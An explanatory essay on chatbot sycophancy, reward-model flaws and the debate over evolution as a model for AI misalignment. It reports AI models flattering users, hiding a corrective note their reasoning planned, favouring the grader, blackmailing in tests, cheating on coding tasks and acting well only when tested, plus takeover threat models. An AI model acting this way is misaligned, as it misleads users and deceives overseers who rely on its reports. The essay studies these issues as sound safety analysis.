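It is simple in principle to tell them apart by scoring the flattering answers with the reward used in training. If they score higher than honest answers to the same questions, the reward is flawed. If they score lower, the chatbot has learned something other than what the reward favors.

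OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives no such scores, but it points mainly to a flawed target, since the company had added a reward that sometimes favoured agreement. Human approval seems to have the same flaw. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), summarises a study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models judged real accounts of personal conflicts. People sided with the writer 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often, by Lee's reading of the figures. In an experiment with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model left them surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more and were keener to use it again, so a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would still favour flattery.

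Gao and colleagues measured a different gap, the one between smaller reward models and a gold model whose judgement was correct by definition. They say their main limitation is that they left out the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want.

The GPT-4o case may also include some wrong learning. Conversations about starving oneself are presumably a tiny part of the thumbs-up data, and many users would not have approved of the affirmations. The chatbot could have learned to agree with people in harmless conversations and then done the same in dangerous ones.

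Some deference also appears before any training against a reward. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) traced the behaviour through 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model, which had learned only to predict text, shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt. Base models largely did not drop an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did. A reward therefore probably did not create the tendency to follow claims in the prompt, although it may have failed to remove it. The tendency to give way to objections came from something in the later training, but a reward may not have caused that either, because later training includes copying example answers as well as optimising for preferences.

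Models can give in to users even when their private reasoning still contains the correct position. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, Tang and colleagues found this in 50% to 89% of the turns they analysed in which a model gave in. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified agreement as a lie in its reasoning and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. This would fit a model that had learned to please users, and also one that seeks reward from whatever grades it.

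### Fresh labels and limits on drift

An obvious remedy for a reward model that has left its range is to collect new comparisons of the chatbot's current answers and retrain it. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total drift into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final quality by

β · d · log k.

With β = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds would add about 1.4. The calculation assumes α and β stay constant across rounds, and it must break down when the rounds become very short. They did not run the experiment. Wang and colleagues warn that a chatbot and its grader can also develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other.

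New human labels correct a reward model that is wrong about what people approve of, but they don't help when people approve of the wrong things. The GPT-4o update had plenty of new human feedback, and that feedback was part of the problem. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this in a mathematical model. If a system judges its own improvements by the wrong standard, searching harder leads it to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving.

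Limiting drift means stopping near the top of the curve, which in the worked example is at about 147 answers to choose among. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows theoretically that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed and imperfect measure of outcomes ends in catastrophe, whereas limiting its capabilities by the right amount gives good results. The right amount is hard to find in practice because the reward model's score keeps rising past the peak.

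A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model is the usual way to limit drift, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping training early. For a given divergence, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Because a limit on drift keeps the chatbot close to its starting model, it also tends to preserve any deference that model already had.

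Penalising flattery directly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, might push a chatbot past the intended tone and make it too harsh, similar to peak shift in pigeons. The Anthropic report that found less sycophancy in Sonnet 5 also found slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Nobody has shown that training against flattery caused this increase, but developers who penalise flattery need to measure harshness too.

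## The dispute over evolution as a model of AI training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think chatbots learned to flatter people in much the same way squirrels evolved to hoard nuts. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. They think it would do so without malice, as a side effect of pursuing goals nobody intended. Evolution is their main model for how an AI would come to have such goals.

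### Squirrels, taste buds and gradient descent

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the book's online supplement, sets out the argument. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters without a brain that could understand winter and plan to survive it and breed in spring. A simple urge to hide nuts was much easier for mutation to produce, and it worked well enough. The urge is still crude, and a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. Human tastes arose similarly, because linking sweetness to an existing reward system took far less genetic change than building in a concept of nutrition.

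Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection leaves animals with whichever drives were easiest to produce and useful at the time. These drives are "brittle proxies" for fitness. Intelligence and technology later create new options, some of which satisfy a drive without the benefit to fitness, as contraceptives do. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It also strengthens whatever improves behaviour most readily, so it should leave an AI with drives that it can satisfy without meeting its training target, once it is capable enough to find new options.

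The training data often don't determine which drive an AI acquires. A drive to be helpful and a drive to get people to say it was helpful fit the data equally well, as running right and seeking the coin did in CoinRun. Yudkowsky and Soares expect complications from any method that grows a mind without anyone understanding how it works, including methods with no parallel in biology. They don't claim that AIs will have animal instincts in particular.

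Yudkowsky had made a shorter version of the argument in 2022. He wrote that people stayed close to what evolution selected for even after they took up farming, until contraception and other technology arrived too fast for natural selection to follow. Kaj Sotala quotes and disputes the passage in an essay with the alternative title *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. An obvious objection is that people do care about having children. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, tests how close that comes to caring about fitness by asking whether readers would welcome being killed if something then used their atoms to spread their genes.

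Contraception is good evidence that a drive can stop promoting fitness when people gain new options. The main dispute is whether gradient descent is similar enough to natural selection for the same to happen to AIs.

### Genomes, brains and training runs

Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) argues that evolution is not a good model of AI training. It mainly responds to the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept its goals aligned stop working. Supporters of this prediction point out that human abilities grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

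Pope attributes that explosion to a peculiarity of evolution, which adjusts genomes while the brains they build do nearly all the learning. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one. For most animals, everything the brain learned is lost at death, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers have no comparable body of lost learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing into training one large network.

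The same distinction affects the argument about goals. Each modern person learns what to want afresh, from different experiences than their ancestors had, rather than learning it in the ancestral environment and then moving to a city. Pope therefore describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same learning system. Comparing them shows, unsurprisingly, that different training produces different behaviour, but not what one trained system does when its inputs change.

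This objection is strong where people learn their goals, as they learn what their society admires, but much weaker for inherited responses. A mayfly can be attracted to a road without having grown up among roads, because asphalt is a new input to an old mechanism. The taste for sugar is also largely inherited, although people learn which foods satisfy it. So the animal cases may be a better model of distribution shift than the human ones that Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise.

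Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that Pope's account of separate training runs should not reassure anyone, because if the result depends on the details of the data and training conditions, developers face the same uncertainty each time they train a more capable system in a new way. Pope had also argued that repeating evolution's failure would require developers to create an inner learner deliberately, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Mowshowitz replies that an inner learner could cause trouble without anyone intending it, and that it would need only to outperform the outer process in the relevant ways.

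Researchers also disagree about which part of AI corresponds to which part of biology. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution, and what a model picks up from the text in front of it to human learning. Buckman points out that deep learning separates training from use, whereas people seem to learn all the time. On this view, a model that learns a lot during a long task is like a person growing up in a new environment, and its goals could change in a similar way. If a model learns little after training, Pope's comparison fits better.

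Steven Byrnes rejected the analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He expected people to design the main learning algorithm and leave at most some of its settings to an automatic search. In a 2025 review of the dispute, he replaced evolution with Ev, an imagined overseer of human learning. This avoids the objection about genomes but keeps the historical point that modern people do and want many things Ev would never have expected 100,000 years ago.

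One reply to Byrnes is that much of human behavior has stayed the same. People still avoid injury, even though the dangers now include cars. An AI could plausibly keep an aversion to killing people, however strangely it behaved in other ways, if almost every part of its training had reinforced that aversion across many kinds of situation. But Ev could not have prepared people for options that did not yet exist, and an AI that was averse to killing could still do harm in other ways.

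### How much one species can prove

Pope puts his case in terms of probability. Let E be the fact that humans do not try to maximise their fitness, and let T be the theory that optimising a mind for one thing generally gives it goals that differ from that thing. The evidence for T depends on the ratio

P(E | T) / P(E | not T).

If evolution would have produced E whether or not T is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and E is no evidence about T. Pope's formal example is about the sharp left turn, but he reasons the same way about goals.

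Mowshowitz answers that if people had turned out to consciously maximise their fitness, and human abilities had grown slowly, everyone would have taken this as good news about AI. He concludes that the opposite finding must be bad news to some degree.

Both can be nearly right. Suppose the probability of T starts at 50%, and the chance of E is 99.9% if T is true and 95% if it is false (these numbers are invented). Observing E raises the probability of T only to about 51%. If people had been fitness-maximisers, it would have dropped to about 2%. Mowshowitz is correct that this result would have been very informative, even though observing E barely changes the estimate.

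The harder it was for evolution to produce a fitness-maximiser, the less its failure to do so indicates about AI training. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay that partly agrees with the worry about AI, argues that the task was practically impossible because no genome could reliably make an adult pursue such an abstract goal whatever its upbringing. On this view, the failure is little evidence about whether developers can give a goal to a network whose weights they adjust directly. The essay accepts only that selection can produce a mind whose goals differ from the selection criterion.

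It adds that analogies lose their value once there is direct evidence. Someone estimating the casualties of a particular war should use reports from that war, if they are available, rather than the fact that most wars have fewer than a million casualties. Experiments on trained agents and language models provide this kind of direct evidence. One reader responded that the underlying argument never depended on evolution. People who know only that a complicated system scores well in training do not know how it does so, so they cannot safely infer what it will do elsewhere without studying it further. Pope's objections do not defeat this version, but it gives no reason to expect disaster rather than a milder failure.

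### Dogs, hens and failures that nobody sees

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) points out that nobody could pause natural selection, check its progress, try some clever test cases and make changes. AI developers can do all of this, and they can also add the new situation to the training data. Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* makes this point about ice cream. According to a reader's summary, evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise an AI for behaviour they dislike.

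*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* therefore compares training to breeding. People bred dogs to behave well around humans, not for general fitness, and by that standard breeding worked rather well. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. The essay concedes that a superintelligent dog might still prefer a world full of ideal owners to one full of actual people.

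Breeding can also go wrong. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis between an optimist and a pessimist, gives two examples. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate larvae instead of ones that bred less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got hens that bullied their neighbours into laying fewer. The optimist replies that these results surprise only a breeder who has not thought carefully about the selection pressure. That is true, but the breeders discovered these failures because they could see what the animals were doing.

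A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each training run has a chance g of producing the intended goal, a chance v of producing a wrong goal that tests reveal, and a chance h of producing a wrong goal that tests miss. If the developers discard every model that fails and train a new one, the chance that the model they finally accept has the intended goal is

g / (g + h).

If 30% of candidate models are good, 60% are bad and fail testing, and 10% are bad but pass (invented numbers), discarding the failures raises the share of good models from 30% to 75%. Evolution had no equivalent of this step. Repeating the same tests will not raise the share further, because the remaining bad models pass them. If developers instead retrain a model that fails, and it learns to behave well only when it expects a test, the share of bad models that pass grows. This is why Davis's pessimist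 dismisses the good behaviour of current models, which developers optimised to seem good.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply, in a supplement that Kraus cites, that an AI that is safe to test is too weak to kill everyone, so tests on it do not show how a stronger one would behave. Kraus doubts that the break between weak and dangerous systems will be so clean. Mowshowitz thinks that relying on tests of weak systems assumes the conclusion, because the worry is that current techniques will fail as abilities grow. If abilities increase gradually, developers should get some warning from partial failures, although some failures may go unnoticed.

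### Forecasts and changed descendants

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, object that the analogy yields no testable forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that future superintelligent AIs will have strange goals, but they treat friendly behaviour in current AIs as weak evidence because training rewarded it. Barnett et al. write that, by the same reasoning, a coworker's home-made cookies might be part of a plot to poison the office.

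The book's supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour by existing models as evidence of "alien drives", including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and the flattery of the GPT-4o update. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things. This counts against the word "alien", but not against the claim that the models acquired drives their developers did not intend. A reader of the essay added that an AI with ordinary selfish human preferences would also be dangerous if it became powerful enough.

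The cookie example depends on people already knowing that colleagues almost never poison an office. There is no similar record for superintelligent AIs. When two goals predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour doesn't change the odds between them, as in the CoinRun training levels. The disagreement is therefore about the starting odds. Yudkowsky and Soares think that most goals that would make an AI act nicely in training would turn out badly in a powerful AI, while Barnett and colleagues think that a murderous goal is implausible without specific evidence for it.

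The complaint about forecasts is fair for the broad argument, because a theory that an AI will want something unpredictable cannot be wrong about what the AI will want. Narrower versions can be proven wrong. If proxies form wherever training does not separate them from the target, moving the coin should reveal one, and it did. The test on o3 found a growing preference for the grader, when it could have found none. These experiments support the claim that proxies diverge from their targets, but do not test the claim that the outcome is fatal.

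In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson objects that the argument applies equally to human descendants, who will also change through selection and learning. If nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, and most possible minds want things that are worthless or deadly to others, people should fear their own descendants as much as they fear AIs. Some readers told him that AIs will change faster. Hanson replied that human culture also changes quickly, and that the number of years matters less than how much the minds experience. He also suggests that people might have a long period in which to react to what AIs do and reward them accordingly.

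A comment on his essay compares minds to engines. Random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but skilled engineers can improve it. Similarly, people who value love and fun can deliberately raise children who value them too. The comparison explains why some changes are more dangerous than others, but it also applies to deliberate changes that developers could make to AIs.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, suggests a better answer to Hanson. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human friendship and love depended on particular conditions, and that even a second run of evolution from something like a jellyfish would almost certainly not produce them again. Human descendants inherit brains that those conditions shaped, and AIs do not. But this answer relies on knowing something about how a process affects the goals it produces, so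 someone who uses it can't also maintain that training reveals nothing about what an AI will want.

### Five differences between evolution and training

Whether evolution is a useful guide depends on how it differs from training, and on which way each difference cuts.

| | Evolution | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the process adjusts | A genome, which guides the growth of a brain | Every weight in the network |
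| Information in each update | A few bits per generation | A slope for each of billions of weights |
| Variety of training | The situations that ancestors met | A vast range of text and many chosen tasks |
| Control of the environment | Nobody, except when people breed animals | Developers, mostly until release |
| Correction of errors | Many generations, if the population survives | Often days or months after someone notices |

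Adjusting the weights directly makes a learned proxy less likely to diverge from its target, as long as training includes cases where the two differ. A genome could not contain the idea of fitness, but a language model can represent human welfare in some detail, and training can link that idea to the model's behaviour. Barnett and colleagues think this makes gradient descent more like human learning than like evolution. Human learning is fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

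Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference. They argue that a genome is too small to specify every situation in which lying is advantageous, so real honesty was a simpler way to appear honest, whereas a neural network is large enough to store that information. They add that a model can understand friendliness without being friendly, much as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. Direct control removes one cause of decoupling, but it also removes a pressure that may have made some people sincere. The second effect is more speculative because nobody has established how human honesty evolved.

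More information in each update also reduces decoupling, as long as the training signal is right. In the simplest calculation, if one offspring in eight survives to breed, its survival provides at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about which genes work. The human genome has about 3 billion bases at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model, has 405 billion weights at 2 bytes each, or 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much. Davis's optimist argues that developers can specify billions of examples of what the model should do, and that this dense supervision leaves much less room for odd drives than evolution did.

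But if the signal is wrong, a network can learn the mistake just as thoroughly. Its large capacity also lets it store many separate habits that work only in particular contexts. Yudkowsky and Soares make what they call a wild guess that Llama 3.1 405B is largely a huge set of fairly shallow patterns. The model has 126 layers with about four steps each, so it can take only about 500 steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. They acknowledge that models had become less shallow by 2025, partly because newer ones reason at length in writing.

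Varied training makes narrow proxies less likely to survive. Pope adds that language models learn from an enormous range of web text, and that current methods for shaping their behaviour work in spite of it. The ancestors of most animals encountered far less variety; those of mayflies, for example, never encountered roads. But variety may also favour a proxy that works throughout training, such as pleasing the grader, and so make a more general kind of decoupling more likely.

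Control of the environment makes decoupling less likely during training, for the same reasons that breeding works. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use the comparison with domestication to answer a different argument, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, that competition will make AIs selfish. They reply that blind selection tends to favour selfishness, but breeders with foresight can select for docility, even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

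Developers lose some of this control as soon as they release a model. Users bring new requests, and some search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to face inputs chosen to defeat it. The cuckoo's calls suggest a reason, because cuckoos evolved to exploit a response in other birds that benefited them. People or other AIs would benefit greatly from a capable AI's cooperation, so they would have a motive to look for inputs that trigger it. After release, decoupling could therefore be more likely for an AI than for an animal whose environment changes by accident.

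When a failure is visible, developers can correct it much faster than natural selection can. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, while selection may need many generations to change a beetle's taste in mates. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep correcting AIs through a long middle period, in which the AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such an AI to Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but could not take over the world.

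Correction has to keep pace with changes in AI systems and their uses, though, and both change quickly. Pope thinks the riskiest kind of fast progress would come from AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the feedback could carry them away from human values. People could still correct an error in such a system, but they would have to notice it before later versions learned from it.
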